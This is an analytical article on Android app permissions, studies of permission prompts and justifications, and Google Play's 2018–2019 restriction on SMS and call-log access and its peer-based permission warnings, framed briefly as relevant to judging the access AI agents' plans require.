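# App store reviews that make developers justify sensitive permissions, and what they suggest for AI plans

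## Permissions, over-requests and the checks that existed before 2018

Most people get software for their phone or browser from a store run by the maker of the operating system or browser, such as Google Play for Android phones, Apple's App Store for iPhones or the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions. A store can refuse or remove software. Since 2018, Google's stores in particular have used that power to restrict access to sensitive data. For example, a developer whose app would read text messages has to explain in writing why it needs them, and a reviewer may reject the explanation. Before that, users mostly made the decision themselves, by tapping a button on a prompt.

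AI agents raise the question again. These programs carry out a task by taking a series of steps in someone's mail, files and accounts, and somebody has to decide whether the task needs all the access that an agent's plan implies. App stores have been making the same decision about apps for years, and researchers have partly measured the results.

### How Android permissions work

A permission is a named right to use certain data or functions, enforced by the operating system or browser. Android keeps each app apart from other apps and from most of the user's data, so an app needs a permission to use anything outside its own compartment. The developer lists these permissions in the manifest, a file included in the app. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) reproduces part of WhatsApp's manifest, which has one line each for the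 camera, the phone's state and the internet.

A torch app, whose only purpose is to turn on the phone's flash, might list READ_CONTACTS and INTERNET in its manifest. The first permission lets the app read the user's address book, and the second lets it send data elsewhere. The manifest gives no reason for either. Android checks that READ_CONTACTS is listed before it lets the app read a contact, but it has no way to judge whether a torch app needs the address book.

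Before Android 6.0 came out in October 2015, users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions at installation or do without the app. Since then, Android has shown a dialog at run time for the permissions it classes as "dangerous", which guard personal data. The user can refuse a torch app access to contacts, still use the torch, and change the decision later in the settings. Permissions classed as "normal", such as INTERNET, still bring up no dialog.

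The newer model had two weaknesses. Android grouped permissions, so once a user granted an app one permission in a group, the app could get the others without another prompt. Developers could also keep the old all-or-nothing screen by building their apps for an older version of Android, as Taylor and Martinovic (2016) point out in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*. Google did not stop new apps and updates from doing this until late 2018.

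### Three kinds of over-request

An over-request is a request for a permission that the software's stated function does not need, or for broader access than it needs. The torch app's line requesting access to contacts could be an over-request in three ways, and each would take different evidence to detect.

An app may request access to the address book even though its code never uses it. Code analysis can detect such unused permissions by listing the system functions that the app's code calls, looking up which permissions those functions require, and comparing the result with the manifest. Solanki and colleagues recount that Stowaway, a research tool from 2011, did this for 940 apps and found that about a third had permissions their code didn't use. The method needs an accurate map from functions to permissions, which researchers have had to reconstruct, and Stowaway could not follow calls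 that a program assembles only as it runs. A developer's written reason is poor evidence that the code uses a permission, because a reviewer who reads "lets users invite their friends" cannot tell whether any such code exists. Having to write a reason may still lead an honest developer to notice the unneeded request and delete it.

A torch app may also use its contacts permission for a purpose outside its function, such as passing the address book to an advertiser. A written reason can expose this if the developer admits to the advertising or cannot name anything a torch does with contacts. If the developer invents a feature, the written reason will pass, and someone has to trace the data from the function that reads the contacts to the function that sends them. Static analysis does this by reading the code without running it, which scales to hundreds of thousands of apps but shows only what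 could happen. Dynamic analysis runs the app and records what does happen, but only on the paths the tester reaches. Some developers could not give a true reason even if they tried, because an advertising library inside an app shares all of the app's permissions, and the manifest does not separate the library's permissions from the app's.

Finally, the torch app may have a real feature that needs one phone number, such as sending a friend an invitation, but request the entire address book for it. Code analysis finds nothing wrong, because a working feature uses the permission. A written reason helps most with this kind of over-broad request, because once the developer has named the feature, a reviewer can ask whether narrower access would be enough, as it often is. Android's contacts picker is an example of a system picker, an operating system screen where the user chooses which items to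 give the app, so that the app needs no access to the rest. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), an account by Google's own engineers, lists a preference for pickers over wide access among Android's design principles.

### The scale in 2016

Taylor and Martinovic provide the best picture of Google Play before the rules. They compared seven snapshots of the store taken between October 2014 and June 2016, the last of which covered just over two million available apps. About 71% of apps requested at least one dangerous permission. The table shows the share of apps that requested some of these permissions, and how many times an app added each one and then dropped it during the study.

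| Permission | Share of apps, June 2016 | Added, then dropped |
|---|---|---|
| READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE (shared files) | 59.3% | 954 |
| ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION (precise location) | 25.3% | 558 |
| READ_CONTACTS | 6.14% | 210 |
| SEND_SMS | 3.63% | 57 |
| READ_CALL_LOG | 2.45% | 165 |
| WRITE_CALENDAR | 1.35% | 7,574 |
| READ_SMS | 1.24% | 48 |

In a store of two million apps, the 1.24% for READ_SMS comes to roughly 25,000 apps whose developers wanted to read the user's text messages.

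Apps were also requesting more permissions over time. Most apps were not updated from one quarter to the next, but of those that were, 13.2% added at least one permission and 7.9% removed at least one. In a random sample of 20,000 apps, 4.8% of the free ones added permissions, compared with 2.1% of the paid ones, which Taylor and Martinovic suggest may reflect the needs of advertising libraries. The gap by popularity was wider, with 18% of apps with over a million downloads adding permissions, compared with under 5% of the rest. Popular apps may gain features faster, but the snapshots cannot show whether that explains the gap.

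These figures count the apps that requested a permission in their manifests, but they don't measure how many needed it. The added-then-dropped cases come closest to a count of over-requests, since a developer who withdraws a permission within months probably never needed it. Taylor and Martinovic treat these cases as a lower bound because snapshots three months apart miss quick reversals. The count also misses unneeded permissions that developers never removed. Because the baseline measures only requests, a later fall from 1.24% would not show how many of the apps no longer requesting the permission had a good use for the messages.

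### Why the user's consent was a weak check

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the installation screen in 2012 with an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. They found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions, and only 3% of those surveyed showed that they understood them. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, Benton, Camp and Garg added a text warning to the screen and still found the permissions ineffective, while an app's download count strongly affected whether people installed it.

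Moving the permission prompt to run time improved its timing but gave users no new information. Taylor and Martinovic cite a market experiment in which 40.4% of users continued to accept intrusive and unnecessary requests at run time.

Mayrhofer and colleagues describe Android as a system of consent by three parties, the user, the developer and the platform, any of whom can veto an action. They regard meaningful consent from the user as by far the hardest of the three to obtain. Frequent prompts make people blind to prompts, and most users are not experts, so the system ought not to hand them technical questions it finds difficult itself. Apply the model to the torch app and all three parties agree: the developer by writing the line, the platform because the request is well formed, the user by tapping "allow". Nobody has looked into whether the torch needs contacts. (Google Play's store policies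 lie outside the model that the paper describes.)

Even an attentive user would have struggled to identify malicious apps from the permissions they requested. *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy* (Egelman, Felt and Wagner, 2012) reports that 73% of malicious apps used SMS functions, compared with only 3% of legitimate ones. But malicious apps are rare. If one app in a thousand were malicious (a figure chosen only for illustration), about one in 42 of the apps with SMS functions would be, and a user who refused them all would almost always be refusing an honest developer. The request alone therefore doesn't separate the two groups well enough, but the developer's reason for it might.

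### Reasons written for users

Apple let developers add a "purpose string" to an iPhone permission dialog, an optional line saying what the access was for. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) tested whether purpose strings changed what people did, in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*. The details here come from class slides by Xu that bear the paper's title. Participants saw screenshots of one request with an explanation and one without, then a request from an invented app called Party Planner with one of 14 texts. The 568 participants approved 74% of the requests that had a purpose string and 66% of those that had none, a statistically significant difference. People rated some of the 14 texts higher than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly among them. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about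 40 people saw each text, so only a large difference would have shown up.

Few developers took the opportunity to explain their requests. About 80% of 4,400 free iPhone apps requested access to protected data, and only 19% of those gave any purpose string. Of 30 iPhone developers the researchers questioned, 17 said they knew purpose strings existed.

Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, tested the effect of giving a reason separately from the effect of timing. They built interactive mock-ups of 30 Android apps in four versions each, with the permission request either at launch or at the moment of use, and either with or without a reason. Each of 473 paid online participants worked through four apps, one per combination. Participants granted 74% of requests made at launch without a reason and 92% of requests made at the moment of use with a reason.

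The reason had the larger effect, multiplying the odds of a grant by 2.73, compared with 1.48 for good timing. These are ratios of odds, so the first does not mean that people were 2.73 times as likely to agree. A grant rate of 74% is equivalent to odds of about 2.8 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.73 gives 7.8 to 1, or 89%, and multiplying again by 1.48 gives the 92% that the researchers report.

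Participants also felt better informed when they saw a reason. But when the researchers asked them to recall what it had said, only 49% of the answers were right, and 37% of participants believed that the operating system, rather than the developer, had written it.

Every reason in that experiment followed one template and gave a sensible purpose, so the experiment tested whether having a reason mattered. *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) tested whether the wording of the reason mattered. The researchers combined phrases from real Android apps into 320 wordings and showed four to each of 960 participants. Half of the wordings named a function ("to scan your documents") and half gave a vague reason ("for the app to work correctly"). The specific wordings left people feeling slightly better informed, but had no significant effect on whether they granted the permission (odds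 ratio 1.12). The researchers acknowledge that their design could have missed a small effect.

One kind of content, assurances about privacy, did influence participants. Adding the sentence "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" raised the odds that they would grant a permission by 43%, though they could not check the claim. They also felt better informed when the text mentioned a privacy policy on the developer's website, even though it included no link and gave them no actual information.

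So the content of a reason mattered somewhat. Reassurance helped the developer, while greater precision had no detectable benefit. But participants in these experiments were judging screenshots and mock-ups, with none of their own data at stake, and neither of the two Android experiments tested a reason that made no sense for the app, such as a torch app reading contacts "to improve the light". Still, a developer who wanted more users to grant permission had little incentive to write a more exact reason, and a reassuring false one would have worked well.

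### From the user to the reviewer

Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel propose that those who vet apps for a store should check such promises against what the app does. For most of Android's early history, no one had that job. Felt and colleagues wrote in 2012 that Google did not review or restrict Android applications. Automatic scans for harmful apps came later, but they left it to the store to find something wrong. A scan found little wrong with an app that behaved well but held more access than it needed.

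The rules that began with Google Play's 2018 restriction on SMS and call-log access created a category of restricted permissions, which a store allows only under extra conditions, even if the user would consent. The developer submits a justification, a stated reason for needing the permission, through a form called a declaration. A reviewer now reads that reason and can compare it with the app's description, ask whether a narrower permission would do, and refuse the request.

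A justification rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under user consent, a torch app got access to contacts if the user tapped "allow", even if nobody could establish that it needed them. Now the developer has to show the need or go without. The reviewer may still have only the developer's word for what the code does, so a plausible lie can get through. Some developers will also lose access that their software needs by the store's own rule, because they explained the need badly or the reviewer misjudged it. That mistake was hardly possible when the store asked for no reasons.

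## Google Play's restriction on SMS and call-log access, 2018 to 2019

Google's restriction on text messages and call logs came out of an internal review called Project Strobe. From the beginning of 2018, the company examined how much access outside developers had to Google accounts and Android devices. Google's *Project Strobe* announcement of 8 October 2018 gave the first four results. Google closed the consumer version of its social network Google+, where a bug had given apps access to non-public profile details, potentially affecting up to 500,000 accounts. It also split up the consent screen for Google accounts, so that a user could share a calendar with an app and keep back their documents. The other two changes limited which apps could ask for access at all, one for Gmail and one for text messages and call logs. (A rule for browser extensions followed from Strobe in 2019.)

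Google allowed only certain types of app to access Gmail data, such as email clients, backup services and productivity tools. Wen (2018), in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*, told developers to request only the access their features needed, so an app that only sent mail could not ask to read it. Developers who did not submit their apps for review by 15 February 2019 would lose access to existing users' mail after 31 March. Those who stored mail on their own servers also had to pay an outside firm $15,000 to $75,000 or more for a security assessment. Clean Email, which makes an app for sorting mail, told TechSpot that Google asked for a video and an explanation of every action the app took on users' emails, then tested the app. Its founder accepted the aim but called the fee "overkill" in The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019). The co-founder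 of another small company, which made an unsubscribing tool, said the company might have to shut down.

### From the announcement to the removals

Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play, announced the SMS and call-log policy on the same day as Strobe. Google had always told developers to request only the permissions their apps needed. The new policy allowed only the user's default messaging app to read text messages and only the default calling app to read the call log, with some exceptions. Developers of existing apps had 90 days, until 6 January 2019, to remove the permissions or submit a declaration.

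On 14 January, Bankhead (2019) wrote in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* that over the next few weeks Google would remove apps that still requested SMS or call-log permissions without a declaration. Developers who had submitted a declaration had until 9 March to get approval or remove the permissions. Those who had not submitted one in time could republish with a declaration and get the same extension. Google kept sending violation notices after 9 March. Rony (2019) forwarded one to a developers' mailing list on 28 March, in *Permission Policy for Google Play*.

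Google restricted access mainly because developers had used the permissions for purposes they weren't designed for. According to Bankhead, the permissions existed so that users could pick their favourite dialler or messaging app, but developers had built many other features on them that might not need so much access. For example, an app that wanted to confirm a phone number could read every message on the phone. An app with SMS access could also cost the user money by contacting premium-rate numbers, according to MacSurfer's *Google Play starts manually whitelisting SMS and phone apps*, a copy of a January 2019 Ars Technica article.

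According to the same article, Google changed only the rules of its store, not Android itself, so apps that came preinstalled or from elsewhere could still request the permissions.

### The rule as a decision procedure

A developer whose app has READ_SMS or READ_CALL_LOG in its manifest can apply the rule by answering four questions. The details come from the Google help page in force in April 2024.

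1. Has the user made the app the default for messages, calls or the phone's assistant? If so, the developer may request the matching permissions for the app's core functionality. The app must have default status before it prompts the user, and must stop using the permission when it loses that status.
2. If not, is the use on Google's list of exceptions? The list includes backup, caller ID and the automation of repetitive actions. Google also publishes a list of uses it refuses, and warns that this second list is not complete.
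3. Is the feature part of the app's core functionality? A use on the exception list does not qualify if it is only a side feature of the app.
4. Is there another way to provide the feature? Google grants exceptions only where there isn't, and calls them temporary.

An app that gets through all four still needs Google's approval.

Many requests fail the fourth question because Android offers narrower ways of doing common things. An app can confirm a phone number without any extra permission by using the SMS Retriever API, a set of functions made for verification codes. To send an invitation by text, it can write the message and pass it to the user's messaging app. To start a call, it can open the dialler with the number filled in and let the user press the button.

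Bankhead lists five criteria that reviewers considered in addition to the four questions: whether an average user would understand why this type of app needs full access, how much the feature benefits users, how important the permission is to the core functionality, what risk would arise if all apps with this use had the data, and whether a narrower alternative exists. The fourth criterion concerns a whole class of apps, so a developer with no record of misuse could lose access because others might misuse the data. That may be why Google refuses some uses however well the developer explains them.

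### The declaration and its reviewers

Developers had to write more on an early version of the declaration form than they do now. Truecaller's *Google Play Store app permissions declaration* explains the early form's questions to developers who use Truecaller's software to verify phone numbers. Developers had to describe their app's core functionality in one sentence, name the core functionality that required the permission, and say which of the allowed and disallowed uses applied.

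Truecaller supplied ready-made answers to most of these. It suggested "Mobile number verification" as the core functionality requiring the permission, and the developer could add the app's name. Verification by phone call is on Google's exception list, but verifying numbers is not the main purpose of a shop or a game. If developers followed the advice, reviewers would have repeatedly read the same reason, written by a supplier that knew which answer the list allowed. The page doesn't show how often Google accepted this answer.

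Google's *Declare permissions for your app* describes the current form. Developers tick the supported uses that match their app's core functionality. They must provide a video of the app in use, and a test account if the feature requires a login, and confirm that the details are accurate. A reviewer can therefore see that the feature exists, but neither the video nor the test account shows what happens to the messages after the app reads them.

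Google warns that it may suspend the app or close the developer's account if a declaration is deceptive. Honest developers face a delay, since the review can take several weeks. If they need to release an update urgently, they can remove the permission and publish the new version within several hours. Some developers will presumably give up access their app could have kept in order to get a bug fix to users.

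Accounts differed from the start on whether people read the declarations. Bankhead wrote that "global teams" carefully reviewed each one. Android Police's *Google's new SMS and call permission policy is crippling apps* (2019) blamed automation for rejecting apps that clearly fit Google's exceptions. The developers' main evidence was the stock wording of Google's emails. This evidence is weak because human reviewers can also send stock replies.

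Developers could not find out in advance whether Google would approve a feature. In the Polish forum thread *Publikacja aplikacji w sklepie Play SMS permission*, one developer reported repeated refusals for an app that answered missed calls with a text message. Google's support team told him that it could not comment on his planned changes and did not offer a "pre-compliance check", so he would have to build the new version and submit it. In another thread, *What functionalities in your app require SMS permissions*, a developer reported having tried almost every tick-box without success. A tick-box form makes it easy to try options until one is accepted, which does little to justify the permission.

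### What counts as core functionality

XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions* preserves the 2018 wording, which defined core functionality as the app's main purpose. The store description had to promote this feature most prominently, and the definition added that "no other feature is more central" and that the app would be "broken" without it. By April 2024 Google accepted that an app could have several core features, and asked whether the app would be unusable without them. As written, the later definition is easier for apps that do several things to meet.

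Google asks developers to state their app's core functionality, but its reviewers decide whether to accept the answer. Otherwise, a developer could make any feature core by advertising it. Advertising was not enough for EasyJoin Pro, a case also reported by XDA Developers. EasyJoin shares files and messages between a user's devices, and people bought the Pro version partly to send texts and manage calls from another device. The app's name in the store included "SMS". The developer declared two uses from the exception list, caller ID and companion apps for connected devices. Google replied that both were allowed, but "unnecessary for the core functionality of your app".

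To count as core, a feature must be promoted by the developer and the app must be broken without it, but users may disagree about whether it would be. A customer who bought EasyJoin Pro to send texts from a laptop would call the app broken without texting, while one who only moves files would not notice the difference. Google's definition does not specify whose view counts. The first of its review criteria refers to an average user, which suggests that features for a minority will tend not to qualify.

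XDA Developers saw a general problem for apps with many features, since a reviewer can call each feature incidental to the whole. One way around this was to move the SMS feature into a separate app, where it would be the main purpose. This would benefit privacy, because only people who wanted the feature would install the second app. It still looks like a loophole, since the same code would be reading the same messages. The developer would also have to maintain two apps, with no assurance that Google would approve either.

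### Three apps under the rule

The table applies the four questions to an app that backs up text messages, an app that records calls, and a shop's app that reads the one-time codes the shop sends its customers. None of them is the user's default app for messages or calls.

| | SMS backup app | Call recorder | Shop reading one-time codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the exception list? | Yes, as backup and restore | No, Google lists it as a refused use | No, Google lists it as a refused use |
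| Core functionality? | Yes, the app does nothing else | Recording is, but labelling the recordings may not be | No, the shop exists to sell things |
| Another way to do it? | None on Google's list | None on Google's list | SMS Retriever API, or the customer types the code |
| Result | May apply for approval | Must remove the permission | Must remove the permission |

A backup app can justify SMS access most easily, because it cannot copy messages without reading them. The tick-box in *What functionalities in your app require SMS permissions* covered only "time-limited/non-continuous" backups, whereas the 2024 list of permitted uses includes cloud storage and has no such condition. A general utility that offers SMS backup among twenty other tools could still fail the core functionality requirement.

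XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* explains that call recorders used the call log to match each recording to a phone number. Without the permission, the app can still record but cannot label recordings in that way. Google rejected one of the best-known recorders, ACR. It is less clear whether Google would allow a recorder to use the call log if it were also the user's default dialler. Google lets default diallers use the call log for their other core functions, but its list of refused uses includes call recording without the qualifier "when not default handler", which it attaches to several other uses.

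For the shop, the rule worked as Google intended. The customer still gets a code and the app can still fill it in, but the shop no longer has access to the customer's other messages. If the shop verified customers by phone call instead, it could apply under a listed exception for READ_CALL_LOG, which covers the customer's call history, to confirm one number.

### Tasker and the cost to developers

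Tasker is a paid Android app that automates tasks on a phone, such as sending a text when the user leaves work. Its developer, João Dias, applied for an exception in autumn 2018. Google had no category for automation at the time, so he declared caller ID and message syncing between devices as well as automation. In a reply reproduced by XDA Developers, Google refused, saying that automation was ineligible and that the other two uses were allowed but unnecessary for Tasker's core functionality. Dias prepared to remove every feature that needed the permissions and looked into offering those features through a plugin outside the store, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play Store has denied Tasker access*.

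Many Tasker users protested on Reddit and on Google's bug tracker. By 18 November, Google had added task automation to its exceptions, according to an update to Android Authority's *Google neglects Tasker again, takes away SMS/MMS and call capabilities* (2018). Google had approved Tasker by 4 January 2019, two days before the deadline.

The first refusal was arguably correct under the rule at the time, since automation was not on the list of approved uses. It was therefore not a false rejection, which is a refusal of access that the software needed under the store's own rule. The problem was the list itself, which Google corrected within weeks. Bankhead says the company added several approved uses in those months after hearing from developers.

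Fitting a new category did not guarantee an app approval. Wilde noted in *Google has reinstated SMS and call access to Tasker* that some other automation apps still had no access. Wakdev, which makes Droid Automation, applied under the new category and complained that Google was granting exceptions "in a completely arbitrary way". Android Police suspected that Tasker owed its approval partly to public attention, which smaller apps could not attract.

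Ugly Mugs comes closer to a false rejection. Sex workers in Ireland and the UK used the app to screen calls and texts for clients others had reported as dangerous. Android Authority's *Google’s new permissions policy could cripple popular sex workers’ safety app* (2019) reports that its maker, Safe IQ, applied in December under caller ID and spam blocking, a listed exception. Google refused in February, about a month before the final deadline, saying the function was unnecessary or "not aligned with the core functionality of your app". Users could also search the app's database by hand, so a reviewer could argue that it would work without screening. But a manual search can't warn users while the phone is ringing. If providing that warning was the app's main purpose, Google misapplied its own test.

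Google explicitly refused the use that Cerberus, an app for finding lost phones, made of SMS access. Owners could send a text command to a missing phone that had no internet connection. Android Police reported that the developer removed this function, along with alerts and call backups, to stay in the store. None of the alternatives that Google listed would have replaced the text commands, so users lost the feature altogether, whereas a shop whose app read one-time codes only had some programming to do.

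Developers also objected to the timing. 9to5Google pointed out that the 90 days included three major American holidays and that Google had given contradictory advice about whether developers could simply unpublish an app. By early January, a complaint on Google's issue tracker had drawn more than 620 comments.

The individual cases reflected a disagreement about consent. XDA Developers accepted that inattentive users needed protection, but asked whether it should come at the expense of people who knew what they were agreeing to. The experiments on permission prompts support Google's position for most users, but they are less relevant to someone who has bought Tasker and set up an SMS rule by hand. The policy gave such users no way to override the restriction.

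Google did not publish enough information to show how common wrongful refusals were. Bankhead reported in January 2019 that tens of thousands of developers had either resubmitted their apps to fit the policy or sent in a form. He did not say how many fell into each group, or how many of the forms Google approved. Press reports don't show how common wrongful refusals were either, because developers who got approval had little reason to call a journalist. Google later reported a 98% fall in the number of apps with access to this data, but that figure doesn't show how many apps were wrongly refused.

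According to Bankhead, Google applied the policy to itself and put dozens of its own apps through review on the same criteria. By April 2019, Google was preparing specific guidance for every permission that Android users grant at run time (Google, 2019).

### The exception list since 2019

In January 2019, MacSurfer's article listed nine kinds of app that could get an exception: backup, enterprise management, caller ID and spam blocking, companion apps for devices such as smartwatches, syncing between devices, financial transactions by SMS, budgeting, automation, and calls through an intermediary number. By April 2024 the list had grown to fifteen. The six additions were verification by phone call, protection against SMS phishing, hands-free use in vehicles, emergency alerts, cell broadcast messages, and writing call history to the user's dialler.

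The version in force in November 2024 contained the same fifteen exceptions. Only the list of refused uses was slightly different. For instance, apps that enhance message notifications could now qualify if another exception covered them. All nine exceptions from January 2019 remained nearly six years later, although Google still called them temporary.

Among the later exceptions, the one for SMS phishing is harder to get than some others because a developer must already have a record of protecting users, shown by analyst reports, benchmark tests or similar evidence. A new company with a better filter would have trouble qualifying, since it would need the permission in order to build that record.

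The default-handler rule is still in force in 2026, and Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers* still refers developers to the exceptions. The policy text in Google's *Preview* (2026) also forbids developers from getting the same data through other permissions, outside sources or any other means. For example, a developer whom Google has refused READ_SMS may not reconstruct the messages from on-screen notifications.

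## How far requests fell, 2017 to 2020

In August 2017, fourteen months before it announced that it would restrict SMS and call-log access, Google began to warn developers whose apps requested permissions that similar apps did not request. Developers could ignore the warning and did not have to give a reason.

Google's own staff reported that 59% of the apps the company warned gave up at least one permission, and that the number of apps with access to SMS and call-log data fell by 98%. They published the first figure with comparison groups, which suggest that most of the apps that gave up a permission would have done so without a warning. They gave almost no supporting detail for the 98% figure.

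### How Google found similar apps

*Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) explains how the warning worked. Reading an app's code or running it can't establish for certain whether the app needs a permission, so the researchers looked at its competitors. If almost no other torch app requests access to contacts, a torch app that does probably doesn't need it.

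To make that comparison, Google needed a list of torch apps. The store's categories were too broad, since "Travel and Local" includes both navigation apps and hotel booking apps. Users' clicks were more useful, because someone who is looking at one app and clicks on another that the store suggests may see the two as related. But clicks can also link a game to a forum about the game, they favour apps in the same language, and a new app has none. The researchers therefore combined clicks with the text of each app's store page:

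1. They collected every app's name, category and description, and translated them into English where necessary.
2. They gave each app an identifier, an invented word that stood for that app alone. They wrote the name, the category and each sentence of the description on separate lines, and put the identifier at the start of each line. A further line listed the identifiers of the ten apps most closely related to it by clicks, if there were any.
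3. They used these lines to train a word2vec model, which learns to predict the words that appear near a given word. The model stores each word, and each identifier, as a vector of 200 numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are as good as possible.
4. Words that often appear together end up with similar vectors. The identifiers of a chess app and a draughts app both appear near "board", "piece" and "game", so the two apps end up close together even if nobody has ever clicked from one to the other.
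5. They measured how far apart two apps were by the cosine distance between their vectors *a* and *b*, which is 1 − (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). It is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.
6. They took an app's nearest neighbours as its peers, with a cutoff that left each app with 150 to 200 of them.

The closest app to Gmail was another email app, at a distance of 0.41. A messaging app was 0.68 away, a browser 0.80 and a chess app 0.85.

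To check the method, 17 Google employees rated how similar paired apps were, without knowing which method had matched them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new method's closest matches averaged 0.81. Matches based on clicks alone did almost as well, at 0.79, but clicks produced no matches for about one app in ten. An older method that used only the descriptions scored 0.51. In a second round, which also included some less close matches, the new method scored 0.82 and clicks alone scored 0.66.

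Those more distant matches came from an app's 30 nearest neighbours, but the warning relied on up to 200. The ratings therefore don't show how similar the rest were. If many of those apps did something different, a request could have looked unusual only because the peer group was too mixed.

### What triggered a warning

Google warned a developer if fewer than 1% of their app's peers requested the same permission. For an app with 200 peers, that meant at most one peer requested it. In September 2018 Google raised the threshold to 3%, or at most five of 200 peers.

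Developers saw the warning in a report of the automated tests that Google runs on submitted apps before publication. It included the permission's name, the percentage, and the number of similar apps that had stopped requesting it. Google added that unnecessary permissions "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play", so some developers may have feared ranking lower in search results. Developers who kept the permission got the warning again with their next version.

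The test measured how unusual a request was, not whether the app needed it, so it could not distinguish an app with a new kind of feature from one that over-requested. Peddinti, Taft and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Helping Developers with Permission Requests* that an app may have a feature none of its peers have, and say this is why Google left the decision to the developer.

The method also misses common over-requests. Under the threshold the 2019 paper describes, an app gets no warning for a permission that at least 3% of its peers request, so if one torch app in ten requests contacts, none of them gets a warning. The paper mentions this weakness only for unnecessary permissions that more than 97% of an app's peers request.

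### What developers did after a warning

Between August 2017 and February 2019, Google warned developers about 28,446 permissions in 19,215 apps. Developers removed at least one permission from 11,289 of these apps, the 59% that Google reported. But they removed only 5,725 (20%) of the permissions named in the warnings.

Both figures are correct because developers of the warned apps removed 45,866 permissions that no warning had mentioned, about 89% of all the permissions they removed. Warnings had named the other 5,725. Even if each of those came from a different app, at most 30% of the warned apps did what the warning suggested. Peddinti and colleagues still conclude that 59% of warned apps "adhered to our warnings".

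Developers' responses also depended on the permission. They removed GET_ACCOUNTS, which lets an app list the accounts on a phone, from 65% of the apps warned about it, but removed the camera permission from only 7% of the apps warned about that. Perhaps many of the apps with an unusual camera request did have a use for the camera.

Half of the 5,725 removals took more than three months, since a developer has to release a new version to remove a permission. Some developers who were warned late in the period may have acted after the count ended, so the final figure could be somewhat higher than 20%.

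The researchers suggest that a warning about one permission led developers to review the others. For example, Google issued 29 warnings about READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, but developers removed it from 1,374 of the warned apps. If the researchers are right, a form that requires developers to justify each permission might have a similar effect, whoever reads the answers. But developers also remove permissions for other reasons, such as a change in an advertising library, and the warned apps alone can't show how often that happens.

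### How much of the fall the warning caused

Peddinti and colleagues compared the warned apps with apps that made no unusual requests, and with apps that did make them but whose developers never saw a warning because they did not receive the test report.

| | Warned apps | Unusual requests, no warning | No unusual requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of apps | 19,215 | about 12,000 | over 1 million |
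| Removed at least one permission | 59% | 45% | 9% |
| Permissions removed per app | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Apps with unusual requests often lost permissions even without a warning. The best estimate of the warning's effect is therefore the difference between the 59% of warned apps that lost permissions and the 45% of unwarned apps that did, or 14 percentage points. That is about 2,700 of the 19,215 warned apps. The paper calls this gap a 31% boost, because 59 is 31% more than 45.

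Even the 14 points may not all be due to the warning, because Google did not choose at random which developers would see it. Developers saw it if they had submitted their apps for testing, and such developers may be more careful than others and more likely to remove unneeded permissions without being told. They may also release new versions more often, which gives them more chances to remove permissions. The paper says that the groups had similar proportions of popular and unpopular apps, but does not compare how often the apps were updated or how many permissions they had at the start. The differences between the groups were statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

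Google could easily have run a randomised test by withholding the warning from a random half of the developers who used the test report and comparing the two halves. The researchers do propose controlled experiments, but to compare different versions of the warning.

The period also overlaps with the first months of the SMS rule, so some developers in all three groups would have removed SMS or call-log permissions because of the rule. If the warned apps had more of these permissions, the warning's measured effect includes some of the rule's effect. The paper breaks down its results for 20 permissions, but not for READ_SMS or READ_CALL_LOG, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

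Two larger numbers in the paper have no comparison group. Developers who had seen a warning removed another 60,993 permissions from 18,997 of their other apps, which had not received one. The paper does not report how many they would have removed anyway. The researchers also estimate that the removals affected 55 billion app installs. They added up the installs of every app that removed a permission after a warning, assuming that all users updated. A phone with several of these apps is therefore counted several times, and the total includes apps that would have removed a permission without a warning.

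Still, the removals are fairly good evidence that apps had requested permissions they didn't need. Developers were free to keep their permissions, so those who gave one up had probably decided their app could do without it. That is harder to infer when a store threatens to remove the app.

### The 98% figure

On 30 May 2019, less than three months after the final deadline, Smith (2019), a vice-president of engineering at Google, reported in *Update on Project Strobe* that the number of apps with access to SMS and call-log data had fallen by "more than 98 percent". Ahn (2020) repeated the figure in February 2020 in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* and added that the remaining 2% were apps that needed the data for their core function.

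Neither post says how many apps had access before the rule, or when Google started counting. Without the starting number, readers cannot tell whether 2% is a few hundred apps or several thousand. They can also mistake what the percentage refers to. TechRadar's *Google clamps down on Android app access to personal data*, for example, reported that 98% of Android apps did not ask for SMS and call data. That would have been close to true even before the rule, since fewer than 4% of apps requested any one of these permissions in 2016.

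A fall in the number of apps is also hard to interpret when the store itself is changing. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* (2022) describes how Google began removing outdated apps in 2018 on a larger scale than ever before, and how the total number of apps dropped substantially. An earlier study of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had overlooked this clean-up in its explanation of why so many apps left the store. The clean-up cannot account for most of a 98% fall, because the store still had millions of apps. But some apps that no longer have SMS access may have left the store for reasons unrelated to the SMS rule.

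Google also doesn't say in its posts how many apps changed and how many it removed. Smith says apps switched to less sensitive permissions or dropped minor features, and Ahn credits developers who updated their apps. Neither mentions removals in connection with the 98%, although Bankhead had announced in January 2019 that Google would remove apps whose developers had not submitted a declaration.

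Google may have removed many apps because their developers never updated them to drop READ_SMS. Taylor and Martinovic found that 86% of apps went without an update from one quarterly snapshot to the next, and a developer who has abandoned an app is unlikely to meet a 90-day deadline. An update that drops READ_SMS ends the app's access on every phone that installs it, but removing an app from the store only stops new downloads. Copies already on people's phones may go on reading messages.

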